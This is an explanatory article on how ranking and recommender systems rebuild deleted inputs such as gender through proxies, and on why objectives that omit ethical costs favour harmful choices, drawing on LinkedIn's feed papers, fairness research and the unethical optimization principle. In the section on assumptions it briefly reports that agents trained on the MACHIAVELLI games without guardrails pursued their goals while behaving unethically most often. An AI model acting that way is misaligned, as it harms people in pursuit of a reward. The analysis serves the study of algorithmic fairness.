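# Proxy variables that reintroduce removed inputs in ranking and recommender systems

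## Ranking systems, their inputs and what a proxy is

A ranking system is software that puts things in order, such as posts in a social media feed, candidates in a recruiter's search or advertisements on a page. A recommender system is a ranking system that produces a separate order for each user, based mostly on records of that user's past activity. An input, or feature, is any piece of data the system receives about a user, an item or a situation. Gender, a postcode, the number of likes on a post and the hour of the day can all be inputs.

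Operators sometimes delete an input because they do not want decisions to depend on it, but some of the remaining inputs may carry much the same information. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a deleted input and that the model can use in its place. A first name can be a proxy for gender, and a postcode for race. How much a deletion achieves depends on which proxies remain and on what the operator has set the system to maximise.

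### From a click to an ordered list

LinkedIn has published enough about its feed for an outsider to follow most of the process behind a recommendation. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company selects candidate posts, and *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how it ranks them.

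When a post appears on a member's screen, LinkedIn logs whether the member stayed on it past a set time (a "long dwell"), liked it, commented, shared it or did none of these. The industry calls this kind of measured activity engagement. The ranking model receives up to 1,000 of the posts the member saw most recently in the past year, each paired with what the member did. Engineers keep only about one in ten of the posts that drew no click, so the 1,000 entries cover a long period even for heavy users.

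LinkedIn then needs a form in which a computer can compare members with posts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item. Ramanujam and colleagues make theirs with LLaMA 3, a language model from Meta. For a member, the model's input is a text that contains the member's name, headline, industry, skills, location, jobs, education and languages, followed by posts that the member engaged with earlier. For a post, the text contains the author's name, headline, company and job title, some popularity figures and the words of the post. Each text yields a list of 3,072 numbers. The similarity of a member m and a post p is the cosine of the angle between their two lists:

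s(m, p) = (m · p) / (‖m‖ ‖p‖)

The team trained the model on five million pairs of members and posts, adjusting it to make the following quantity small:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

s⁺ is the similarity between a member and a post they engaged with. Each s⁻ is the similarity between the same member and a post with no recorded engagement, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when posts the member engaged with move closer to the member and the others move away. "Optimised" at this step means that closeness in the embedding matches past engagement as well as the model can manage, and nobody decides what each of the 3,072 numbers represents.

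Candidate selection involves no further learning. A search compares the member's embedding with those of the posts in an index and passes on the one or two thousand most similar, leaving out posts from blocked authors, posts the member has already seen and posts in languages the member does not understand. The engineers grade this stage by how well its picks agree with those of the ranking model that follows, so in effect they tune it to supply the posts that model scores highly. Training on engagement raised the agreement from 24% to 42%.

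The remaining posts join posts from other sources, and the ranking model scores them, typically 512 at a time. For each post, it outputs the probability that the member will take each action, such as a long dwell, a like or a comment. During training, each prediction incurs a penalty of −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)], where q is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the member took the action and 0 if not. Engineers optimise only accuracy at this step, so the penalty is just as low for a correct prediction about an upsetting post as for one about a useful post.

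A judgement of value enters when LinkedIn combines the probabilities into a single score:

score = w₁ · P(long dwell) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(comment) + …

An objective is the quantity that a system maximises or minimises. For the finished list, the objective is this weighted score, and the weights set how much a comment counts relative to a like. The system sorts the posts by score, and business rules then adjust the order. Many platforms make these adjustments in a separate re-ranking stage. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender training, lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among the aims that companies introduce at this stage.

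People also do some of the optimising. LinkedIn tests whole versions of its system on live traffic and keeps the one with the better figures. Hertel and colleagues' model replaced an older one after raising time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. The log then records what members do with the new lists, and the company uses it to update its ranking models every day.

*OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, merges candidate selection and two rounds of scoring into a single model, and the team reports a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold. In January 2026, X released code for a feed that, according to PPC Land, ranks by predicted engagement and uses no hand-made features. The main input in designs like these is the user's recorded behaviour, which may still reveal a piece of information after its field is deleted.

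### Proxies in one input and in many

Hertel and colleagues' new model uses about 80% fewer inputs than its predecessor. The inputs they dropped added no accuracy once the model had the raw history of posts and actions, because the history already contained the same information. This is called redundant encoding, where several inputs contain the same information, so deleting one input does not delete the information. They also found that the history could not replace figures on a post's popularity, which still improved predictions considerably, since one member's history contains little about how everyone else has reacted to a new post.

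Other data can also reveal information that an operator would rather not have. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early and influential paper on discrimination by algorithms, described this problem in personalisation and advertising. Where decisions draw on months or years of online activity, membership of a demographic group may be "embedded holographically in the history". On Facebook, for example, the paper argued that deleting the profile fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier and fairly informal study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends predicted his own. Such an encoding can have an effect even if the people who run the system don't know it exists. An older example is redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to certain neighbourhoods because the residents were poor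 or people of colour, though the people who did this usually knew that neighbourhood was a proxy for those traits.

Proxies come in two forms that need different handling. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes individual features that reveal a protected attribute, such as the name on a résumé, from combinations of features that do so, such as a browsing history. A first name is a single-input proxy for gender. An engineer can find it by checking the list of inputs and then delete it.

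A listening history on a music service is a combined proxy, in which each song is only weak evidence about the listener. Suppose that women are 1.2 times as likely as men to have played a certain song. Knowing that a listener played it moves the odds that the listener is a woman from even to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. Twenty such songs, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and raise the probability to 97%. Real songs are not independent, since people who like one tend to like similar ones, so the evidence builds up more slowly, but real histories also run to thousands of plays. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a set of online course notes, explains that several slightly predictive features can together predict a sensitive one accurately, and concludes that removing every possible proxy is usually not viable. A music service, for example, could hardly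 recommend music without using listening histories.

LinkedIn's published retrieval design has proxies of both forms. The text that the model turns into embeddings includes the names of members and authors and a long record of behaviour. These inputs make information about gender available to the model, but a list of inputs cannot establish whether its rankings depend on that information. It is also unclear whether the live system still uses names, because VentureBeat's report on the finished redesign mentions "author information" and "profile data" without giving a full list.

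### The other meaning of "proxy"

Writers on machine learning also use "proxy" for an attribute that stands in for an outcome rather than for a removed input. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, quotes the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on how an algorithm finds attributes that can serve as "potential proxies" for an outcome of interest, such as fraud or poor health. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, regularly extend the word to the measured goal itself, as when they call clicks a proxy for what users value.

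An example in Zuiderveen Borgesius's study shows how both meanings of "proxy" can apply to one system. A company wants software to pick out good employees from job applications. It needs a measurable definition of "good" and chooses "rarely late". Suppose that poorer people live further from the centre and lose more time to traffic and unreliable trains, and that people with an immigrant background are poorer on average. Selecting for punctuality then puts people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage, even if they do better work in other respects. Now suppose the company also deletes immigrant background from the inputs but keeps the home address. The address is a proxy for the deleted input, while punctuality is a proxy for being a good employee. If the company deleted the address too, it would still be selecting for punctuality.

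From here on, "proxy" means only an input that reintroduces a removed one, as the address does. A measurable quantity that an operator optimises in place of the actual goal is a "stand-in objective". For example, Hertel and colleagues give LinkedIn's mission as making professionals "more productive and successful", and list the actions its feed optimises for, including long dwells, likes, comments and shares. Ramanujam and colleagues give the target as the number of different members who take at least one such action in a day. Reading and commenting may well make a member more productive, but the system measures those actions rather than productivity.

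### Why operators delete inputs

Blindness is the policy of leaving a protected attribute out of a model's inputs. *Fairness Through Awareness* calls it "fairness through blindness", and most later papers call it "fairness through unawareness". A protected attribute is a trait whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. In the United States, legally protected attributes vary by statute and include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course book for Stanford's MS&E 125. Teodorescu's *Protected Attributes and ‘Fairness through Unawareness’* adds marital status and socioeconomic status as traits tied to social bias.

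Law gives operators a motive to remove inputs such as sex. If a statute forbids employers to decide by sex, an employer accused of doing so can point out that its software has no input for sex, though whether that defense is enough is a harder legal question. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (2022) describes removing sensitive data as an early common practice in machine learning.

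Privacy concerns also discourage companies from collecting sensitive data. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data on race, religion and sexuality, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, reports that most corporate legal and policy teams urge their companies to err on the side of not collecting such data at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) points to a long record of demographic data being used against vulnerable communities. But a company with no record of its users' ethnicity has trouble finding out whether its rankings treat ethnic groups differently. LinkedIn had this problem in 2020, when its researcher Guillaume Saint-Jacques told Fortune (2020) that for many protected categories "we don't have the data". The company instead applied the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality, to things such as the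 number of job listings recommended to each user. Such an index can show that a change has made the distribution more unequal, but not which groups have lost out.

The remaining reason is the belief that a model cannot act on race if race is kept out of its inputs. The Stanford course book calls this the "folk theory" of fair machine learning. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), one of the field's standard papers, rejects the idea in a sentence because of redundant encodings. The idea is still common in companies' public statements. VentureBeat quotes LinkedIn's engineering blog as saying that the ranking model relies on professional signals and engagement patterns, "never demographic attributes".

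The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* recounts that in late 2025 many women reported that their posts reached more people after they hid their gender or made their profiles look masculine. Sakshi Jain of LinkedIn responded, in a statement that appears in Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender as a signal in the feed. Jain added that LinkedIn had tested a number of the posts and found that gender did not influence their distribution. The first claim is about inputs, and it could be true even if the system used proxies that ranked women's posts lower. Only the second claim addresses the women's complaint, and it rests on LinkedIn's own tests. Mathrubhumi quotes a LinkedIn user named Frithiofsson, who said that there was probably no line of code that demoted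 women, but that bias could still emerge through "data inputs, reinforcement loops, and cultural norns".

Two largely independent questions follow. The first is what happens to a system's rankings when an operator deletes an input but keeps the same objective. The second is what a recommender comes to favour when its objective omits an ethical cost, such as the harm a post does to its readers. A feed could still promote whatever makes its users angry after an operator removed all information about gender, and choosing its objective carefully would not necessarily stop it from sorting people by their first names.

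## Why an optimised model rebuilds an input that was deleted

Suppose an operator deletes gender from the inputs of a ranking model and retrains it on the same log with the same objective. The log still contains the same differences in behaviour between men and women. If the remaining inputs carry information about gender that helps predict behaviour, the most accurate model possible with those inputs uses it. A short probability derivation explains why and gives the share of gender's old effect that returns.

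### What a blind model learns

S is the deleted input, X is all the remaining inputs, and Y is the outcome the model predicts, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. E[Y | X, S] is the average of Y among people who share the same X and S, which for clicks is their click rate. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, the score with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. The logarithmic penalty LinkedIn uses to train its feed model is lowest at the same value. Training therefore pushes a model that receives S towards E[Y | X, S], and a model without S towards E[Y | X].

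For an S with two values, the two quantities are related as follows:

E[Y | X] = E[Y | X, S = 1] · P(S = 1 | X) + E[Y | X, S = 0] · P(S = 0 | X)

Here P(S = 1 | X) is the proportion of people with remaining inputs X who have S = 1. The formula holds because people with the same X divide into those with S = 1 and those with S = 0, and their overall click rate is the average of the two groups' click rates, weighted by group size. If S has more than two values, the sum has one term for each value.

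*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to examine insurance, where European rules forbid insurers to price by gender. The paper calls a price calculated without the protected attribute the "unawareness price". This price contains the factor P(S | X), the best guess about S that anyone could make from the other inputs. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) describes an inference about the protected attribute as "implicit in the definition" of such a price.

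The model fits the click rate of people with a given X, which already reflects the proportion of them with S = 1. It can therefore behave as if it had estimated each user's gender, even though it never computes P(S | X) as a separate step and no number inside it represents gender.

The formula describes the best possible predictor, and how closely a real model approaches it depends on how much data the model has and how flexible it is. The formula also assumes that the operator retrains the model without S. If the operator instead feeds a finished model the same value of S for everybody, the weights on the other inputs stay as the original training set them.

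### The change in the weights

In a linear model the effect of deletion is visible in a single weight. Suppose that

Y = a + bS + cX + noise

so b is the effect of S on the prediction and c is the effect of X among people with the same S. Suppose also that S rises on average by d for each unit of X:

S = k + dX + noise

Substituting the second line into the first gives

Y = (a + bk) + (c + bd)X + noise

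Deleting S changes the weight on X from c to c + bd. Economists call this the omitted-variable formula. The added term bd is zero only if S does not help predict the outcome (b = 0) or does not vary with X (d = 0).

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the formula to pretrial release decisions. They predict who will fail to appear in court in an invented population of 50 Black and 50 white people, where 40 of the Black people and 15 of the white people have a criminal record. When race is an input, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to a person's predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Of the 55 people with a record, 73% are Black, compared with 22% of the 45 without one, so d is about 0.505. The formula gives the record a weight of 0.541 + 0.330 × 0.505, or about 0.71, when race is removed. Yang and Dobbie got 0.707 when they ran the regression without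 race.

The example also separates two reasons why group averages still differ after race is deleted. With race in the model, the average predicted risk is 20% for white people and 80% for Black people. Without race, it is 32% and 67%, so the gap falls from 60 points to 35. If the criminal record had kept its original weight of 0.541, the averages would have been 37% and 64%, a gap of 27 points. The remaining 8 points or so come from the extra weight the model gives the record once race is deleted. The 27 points arise because more Black people in the example have a record and a record predicts non-appearance within each race. They may be unjust too, since biased policing can produce criminal records, but they are not a result of deleting race.

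Yang and Dobbie stress that the change in the weight is mechanical. It happens whether or not the inputs cause the outcome, because the formula only relates two regressions on the same data.

The product bd can also be negative. Suppose women respond to a job advertisement more often than men with the same experience, and women in the log have less experience on average. Deleting gender then lowers the model's weight on experience, because low experience now helps predict that a person is a woman and therefore more likely to respond. As a result, the model undervalues experience for everyone, including men.

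With many inputs, deleting S changes the weight on each remaining input by b times the weight that input would get in a regression predicting S from all the remaining inputs. An input that looks unrelated to S by itself can gain weight if it helps predict S in combination with others.

### A worked example

On a hypothetical platform that shows job advertisements, half of the users have S = 1 and half have S = 0. Clicks depend only on S. Users with S = 1 click on a certain advertisement 10% of the time, and users with S = 0 click on it 4% of the time. The platform also records a trait X, which does not affect clicks but is present in 80% of users with S = 1 and 20% of users with S = 0.

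While the model has S, it gives X no weight and scores each user at 10% or 4%. The operator then deletes S and retrains. Among users with the trait, 80% have S = 1, so their click rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 8.8%. Among users without it, the rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%, and the retrained model uses these two rates as its scores. In the notation of the linear model, b is 6 points, c is 0 and d is 0.6, so the weight on the trait has gone from 0 to 3.6 points.

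The average score is now 0.8 × 8.8% + 0.2 × 5.2% = 8.08% for users with S = 1 and 5.92% for users with S = 0. The gap between the two groups was 6 points and is now 2.16, so 36% of it has returned through a trait that the model previously did not use.

When the outcome depends on S alone, as it does here, the share that returns equals the share of the variation in S that the remaining inputs can predict (the R²). The correlation between S and the trait is 0.6, so 0.6², or 36%, returns. A proxy with a correlation of 0.2 would bring back 4%.

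A single weak proxy therefore has little effect, but platforms usually have many. Suppose there are three traits like X, independent of each other among users with the same S. The odds that a user with all three has S = 1 are 64 to 1, and that user gets a score of 9.9%, almost what the model gave users with S = 1 before the deletion. Users with two of the traits score 8.8%, those with one score 5.2%, and those with none score 4.1%. The average score is then 8.98% for users with S = 1 and 5.02% for users with S = 0, so 66% of the gap has returned.

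Now suppose that the platform shows the advertisement only to the half of its users with the highest scores. With one trait, these are the users who have it, and 80% of them have S = 1. With three traits, they are the users who have at least two, and about 90% of them have S = 1. The same calculation for larger numbers of traits gives these results, with ties broken at random:

| Traits the model keeps | Share of the score gap that returns | Share of places that go to users with S = 1 |
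|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | 66% | 90% |
| 5 | 81% | 94% |
| 10 | 95% | 98% |

These figures are too high because they assume the traits are independent, while real traits overlap, as the songs in a listening history do. If the three traits were always present or absent together, the share would stay at 36%. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the gap a real recommender restores.

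### Why a ranking enlarges a partly restored gap

In the table, deleting S narrows the gap in average score more than the gap in who sees the job advertisement. With S in the model, every user with S = 1 outranks every user with S = 0, so everyone in the first group sees the advertisement and no one in the second does. With S deleted and one trait kept, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second see it. The gap in average score falls to 36% of its original size, but the gap in the chance of seeing the advertisement falls only to 60%.

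A cut-off has this effect because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. Suppose the click rates had been 10% and 9.9%. After deletion, users with the trait would score 9.98% and the others 9.92%. The difference has no commercial value, but users with the trait would still rank first, and users with S = 1 would still fill 80% of the places.

In practice many other inputs also move the scores, and they would hide a difference this small. A moderate difference would still be visible, and it matters more when there are fewer places. Suppose the scores in two groups of equal size follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. The group with the higher average fills 60% of the top half of the ranking but about 80% of the top 1%, because a small shift of the curve changes the number of people far out in the tail by a large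 proportion.

Even without a cut-off, people look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so sorting by score puts all the men above all the women. Singh and Joachims assume that attention falls with position j as 1/log(1 + j), a standard assumption in research on search engines. If first place gets 1, the men receive 0.71 on average and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure, which is close to the difference between the two averages. Relative to the men, the women get 45% less exposure, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of the field, makes the same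 point about position in general.

An operator who checks only the average scores after a deletion can therefore get a reassuring answer while the list itself remains very unequal.

### When deletion works

If S is independent of the other inputs, P(S | X) is the same for everybody. The blind model therefore averages over S in the same proportions for every user, and nobody's score depends on a guess about their own S. Near-independence may explain why blindness outperformed explicit fairness interventions in a simulation in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025). The paper suggests, among other reasons, that protected attributes in its synthetic data may correlate only weakly with legitimate features, and it cautions that real lending data may contain stronger proxies. *Classification* points to small sets of inputs that researchers have picked by hand to be roughly independent of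 each other. In such a set, S may have no good substitute.

The independence has to hold for all the remaining inputs taken together, because checking them one at a time can miss a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which is a much stronger sign of being an immigrant when the country is also known. In an artificially balanced case, a service has users in France and Germany, and in each country half of them speak French at home and half speak German. If the immigrants are exactly the people whose language does not match the country, the two inputs together identify every immigrant, even though neither is informative alone.

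Deletion is also harmless when S adds nothing to the prediction once the model has X. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case with two ordinary inputs, X₁ and X₂, whose correlations with the protected attribute are 0.1 and 0.9. The expected insurance claim equals X₁, so the best price is X₁ whether or not the insurer knows the protected attribute. The strong correlation with X₂ does not change the price because X₂ does not affect the expected claim. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives the general condition. If Y is independent of S given X, the unawareness price equals a price designed to exclude any inference about S.

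Results can be harmless in this sense and still be unequal between groups. Prices in Lindholm and colleagues' example still correlate with the protected attribute, because X₁ does, and they fail the three most common statistical tests of fairness between groups. Lindholm and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the tests, at least for insurance. Someone who cares mainly about equal results would conclude the opposite.

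S also adds nothing to a prediction when the other inputs determine S exactly, so deleting it changes no score. If accuracy hardly changes after a deletion, S may have been irrelevant, or it may have had a nearly perfect substitute. Yang and Dobbie mention two American tools whose developers reported such a result for race. One predicts violence by people with mental disorders, and the other screens calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right for either tool.

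A model may also be too simple to build the substitute from the remaining inputs. A linear model gives one weight to the language and one to the country, and adds them up. In the balanced French and German example, no choice of weights puts both kinds of immigrant above both kinds of native, so a linear model could not use the proxy, but a decision tree or a neural network could. Tschantz gives the example of a protected attribute that equals the product of two inputs, which a linear model cannot compute. He adds that the linear model may still use a third input if it happens to be a noisy copy of that product. This limitation offers little protection in feeds like LinkedIn's, which run on large neural networks.

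Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, proves a condition under which deleting a proxy ensures that changing it would leave a person's score unchanged. For example, deleting the name on a résumé is sufficient if the name has no causal influence on the remaining inputs. But if recruiters have called back applicants with some names more often than others, the name has already affected the applicants' work histories, which the model still receives. Even when the condition holds, scores may differ between men and women, because inputs that the name did not influence can still correlate with gender.

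### A substitute, or a good predictor

An input can correlate with S without being a substitute for S. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia would rely on it heavily. The model would rely on the test even if it also had race as an input, because the allele leads to the disease. It would therefore be odd to say that the model uses the test as a proxy for race.

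Prince and Schwarcz (2020), two American law professors, discuss an insurer that may not use genetic information. An applicant's membership of a Facebook group can predict insurance claims because it is connected with a genetic predisposition to cancer. If the model had the genetic information, membership would probably stop being predictive. For Prince and Schwarcz, using an input is proxy discrimination when its predictive power depends on the forbidden trait in this way.

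In the linear formula, c = 0 for a pure substitute, and bd = 0 for an input that predicts entirely in its own right. Many inputs are a mixture of the two. In Yang and Dobbie's example, about three quarters of the weight on a criminal record reflects the record's own predictive effect, and the remaining quarter reflects the effect of race.

Separating the two parts requires data on S. In the worked example, clicks depended on S alone. On a second, hypothetical platform, clicks depend on the trait alone, at 8.8% for users who have it and 5.2% for those who do not, and again 80% of users with S = 1 and 20% of users with S = 0 have the trait. Once S is deleted from the log, the two platforms have identical data, so they train identical models and show the job to the same mix of people. The scores are right for everyone on the second platform, but on the first, a user with S = 0 who has the trait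 gets a score of 8.8% when their real click rate is 4%. An analyst who still had S could tell the platforms apart by comparing click rates among users who have the trait. On the first platform, those rates are 10% for users with S = 1 and 4% for users with S = 0, while on the second they are 8.8% for both groups.

Sometimes even complete data can't settle the question. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes two ways a lender could score an applicant. In the first, the lender measures the applicant's financial activity and adds a correction for a surrogate of ethnic origin, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, the score is the applicant's wealth, which correlates with origin and directly determines the chance of repayment. Most people would see the first as profiling and find the second less objectionable. In the paper's example, repayment, origin and score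 have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test that uses only these three quantities can tell the cases apart. Having the other inputs hardly helps, because wealth in the constructed data equals financial activity plus the surrogate.

Kilbertus turns this example into a theorem. Suppose people have agreed which inputs may legitimately pass on the influence of S. Some would include an applicant's choice of university department. No criterion calculated from observed data alone can determine in general whether the best predictor also depends on S through another route. The proof relies on effects that cancel exactly, and an analyst who assumes such cancellations do not occur can learn more from the data. Kilbertus argues, however, that they arise naturally when people design predictors.

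A common test for proxies compares the weight on an input X in models trained with and without the deleted input S, but interpreting the result takes some knowledge of the subject. Tschantz gives the example of two inputs that both match the outcome perfectly. Ridge regression, a method that discourages large weights, gives each input a weight of 0.5 when trained on both and a weight of 1 when trained on that input alone, so by this test each is a proxy for the other.

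### No intent is needed

A model can rebuild a deleted input whether or not the operator wants it to or knows that it has. *Classification* describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA contains information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States, so the model would do better than chance by using ancestry, even though nobody had programmed it to. Removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this, because information about ancestry is spread over the whole genome.

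Tschantz notes that standard algorithms select inputs only for how well they predict the outcome. An operator who wanted a model to use a proxy that did not improve its predictions would have to write the model by hand or choose an unusual algorithm. When the proxy does improve predictions, ordinary training is enough to make the model use it. Prince and Schwarcz call this unintentional but "rational" proxy discrimination, and they expect AI systems to produce it whenever the law bars them from using a predictive trait that no permitted data can measure more directly.

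They also argue that forbidding the most obvious proxies leads a system to use less intuitive ones. The worked example supports this. If the operator notices one of the three traits and deletes it, the share of the score gap that returns falls only from 66% to 53%. In a linear version of the model, the weight on each of the two remaining traits rises from 2.1 to 2.6 points, because each now partly replaces the deleted trait.

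## Why an objective that leaves out ethical costs favours harmful choices

A recommender can have every input it needs and still make harmful choices because its objective omits some of their ethical costs. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) calculated how much this omission matters when software searches a large set of strategies for the one with the highest return. If the objective ignores ethical risk, the software will pick an unethical strategy more often than it would by choosing at random.

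The paper's main example is insurance, where a strategy is a complete rule for turning a customer's details into a quote. In early 2018 a British newspaper reported that several motor insurers quoted appreciably more for a driver called Mohammed Smith than for one called John Smith, with all other details the same. The paper treats such a discriminatory rule as unethical. It defines the term economically, so a strategy is unethical if customers, regulators or others might punish the company on learning of it, for example through fines, compensation claims or boycotts.

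### How a missing cost lifts harmful strategies

Beale and colleagues write the true return of a strategy s as its apparent return, minus a hidden penalty, plus an error:

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

The software picks the strategy s with the highest apparent return, A(s), which is the only information it has. C(s) is the cost of later punishment, which is zero for an ethical strategy and positive for an unethical one. Q(s) covers all other forecasting errors.

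Rearranging gives A = (T − Q) + C. Suppose two pricing rules are each worth 10 to the insurer after all costs, and one of them carries a hidden penalty of 3. That rule has an apparent return of 13, so the software ranks it first. More generally, if T − Q has the same distribution among ethical and unethical strategies, the unethical ones have a higher average apparent return, by an amount Δ equal to the average penalty. The apparent returns of unethical strategies also usually vary more, because some penalties are larger than others. Beale and colleagues write the standard deviation of apparent returns among unethical strategies as 1 + γ times that among ethical strategies.

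The share of strategies that are unethical is η, and p is the chance that the software picks one of them. The unethical odds ratio, Υ (capital upsilon), compares the odds of an unethical choice by the software with the odds of picking one at random:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If 5% of strategies are unethical (η = 0.05), the odds of picking one at random are 1 to 19. With Υ = 10, the odds rise to 10 to 19, so the probability p of picking an unethical strategy is 10/29, or about 0.35. Cutting the share of unethical strategies to 1% would reduce p to about 0.09, which is still about nine times that share.

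In the 2019 preprint, also titled *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues tested the idea on simulated sets of 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. They drew the returns first from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then from a distribution with somewhat fatter tails, in which extreme values are more common.

| Advantage of the unethical strategies | Best strategy is unethical (bell curve) | Best strategy is unethical (fatter tails) | Unethical share of the top 200 (bell curve) |
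|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% | 26% |
| Spread 20% wider | 54% | 34% | 20% |
| Both | 87% | 50% | 39% |

The ethical group has nine times as many strategies, but this gives it only a small advantage. The best of 9,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Raising the unethical group's mean by 0.5 standard deviations nearly closes the gap. Widening its spread by 20% instead raises its best strategy from 3.2 to 3.84, just enough to overtake the ethical group's best. Doing both raises it to about 4.3.

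### Thin tails and fat tails

As the number of strategies grows, the ethical group's lead from its larger numbers shrinks further, and so does the random variation in each group's best draw, while the unethical group's advantage in the mean stays at 0.5. With a billion strategies, that advantage alone would make the best strategy unethical about 70% of the time. If returns follow a bell curve, p tends to one as the set grows when either Δ or γ is above zero, however small η is. For exponential returns, whose tail is somewhat heavier, a higher mean is not enough, and p tends to one only if the unethical strategies also have a wider spread.

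The outcome is different when returns have a fat tail, for example when the chance that a return exceeds x falls as x^−ν. The number ν is the tail index, and a lower ν means a fatter tail. Stretching the returns of the unethical strategies by 1 + γ multiplies their chance of exceeding any high value by (1 + γ)^ν. The odds ratio therefore approaches a fixed limit:

Υ = (1 + γ)^ν

Δ, the fixed addition to the returns of unethical strategies, drops out because it is negligible next to the very large returns at the top. Υ is the factor by which choosing the highest return, rather than choosing at random, multiplies the odds of picking an unethical strategy. With ν = 7, Υ is about 1.4 if the returns of unethical strategies have a 5% wider spread than those of ethical ones, and about 17 if the spread is 50% wider. If 5% of the strategies are unethical, the chance of picking one is about 7% in the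 first case and 47% in the second.

Beale and colleagues advise owners and regulators to sample the available strategies and check whether the returns have a fat tail. If the returns don't have one, the "optimal" strategies are likely to be unethical.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about fat tails. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the gap between the two. If ξ is independent of G and has a much fatter tail, a higher M goes with a lower G among the options with the highest M.

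The two results are compatible because the effect of a fat tail depends on where the extreme values come from. In Beale and colleagues' fat-tailed case, the ethical returns are fat-tailed too, so many ethical strategies reach the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise find that M remains an excellent guide when the goal has the fatter tail. The preprint adds that if unethical returns have a fatter tail than ethical ones, the best strategy in a very large set is almost certain to be unethical. A fat tail in the measured returns is therefore reassuring only if hidden costs did not produce it, which an owner can't tell from those returns alone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), however, describes a case where the gap depends on the goal and a thinner tail in the gap makes the goal deteriorate faster.

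### Do the assumptions hold?

The argument holds only if unethical strategies earn more than ethical ones before penalties. Otherwise, Δ and γ would both be zero and the software would pick unethical strategies only in proportion to their number. The preprint briefly argues that unethical strategies should earn more because someone could presumably tweak almost any ethical strategy to make it more profitable and unethical. That is plausible where a company can exploit customers who don't shop around, but it would need to be tested in each market. *AI Deception* (2023) describes some evidence from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games. Agents trained on these games without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and behaved unethically most often. This evidence is limited because it comes from games whose designers decided what to reward.

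The argument also depends on harmful practices being penalised. In finance the penalties can be very large. Banks have paid more than $276 billion for misconduct, according to a Financial Times tally that the preprint cites. But if a practice harms people who never find out or cannot retaliate, the penalty C is zero and the model classes the practice as ethical. C could instead stand for the harm itself, and T for the value to everyone affected. The arithmetic is the same, but the assumption about equal distributions becomes harder to believe, because it then means that harmful strategies are on average as valuable as harmless ones even after subtracting the harm.

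Strategies are not independent, since two pricing rules that differ by a penny have almost the same return. This correlation lowers the effective number of strategies. In one of the preprint's illustrations, extreme returns along a line of length 1,000 behave as if only points one or two units apart were independent, so sampling the line more finely adds little. Correlation weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the 10,000 strategies in the last row of the table were equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, the chance of an unethical choice would fall from 87% to about 70%.

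### When the strategies are posts

A platform chooses among whole strategies when it tests versions of its feed on live traffic, but within each version it chooses among posts. LinkedIn's system, for example, selects one or two thousand candidate posts for a member, so the simulated results matter more than those for infinitely many strategies.

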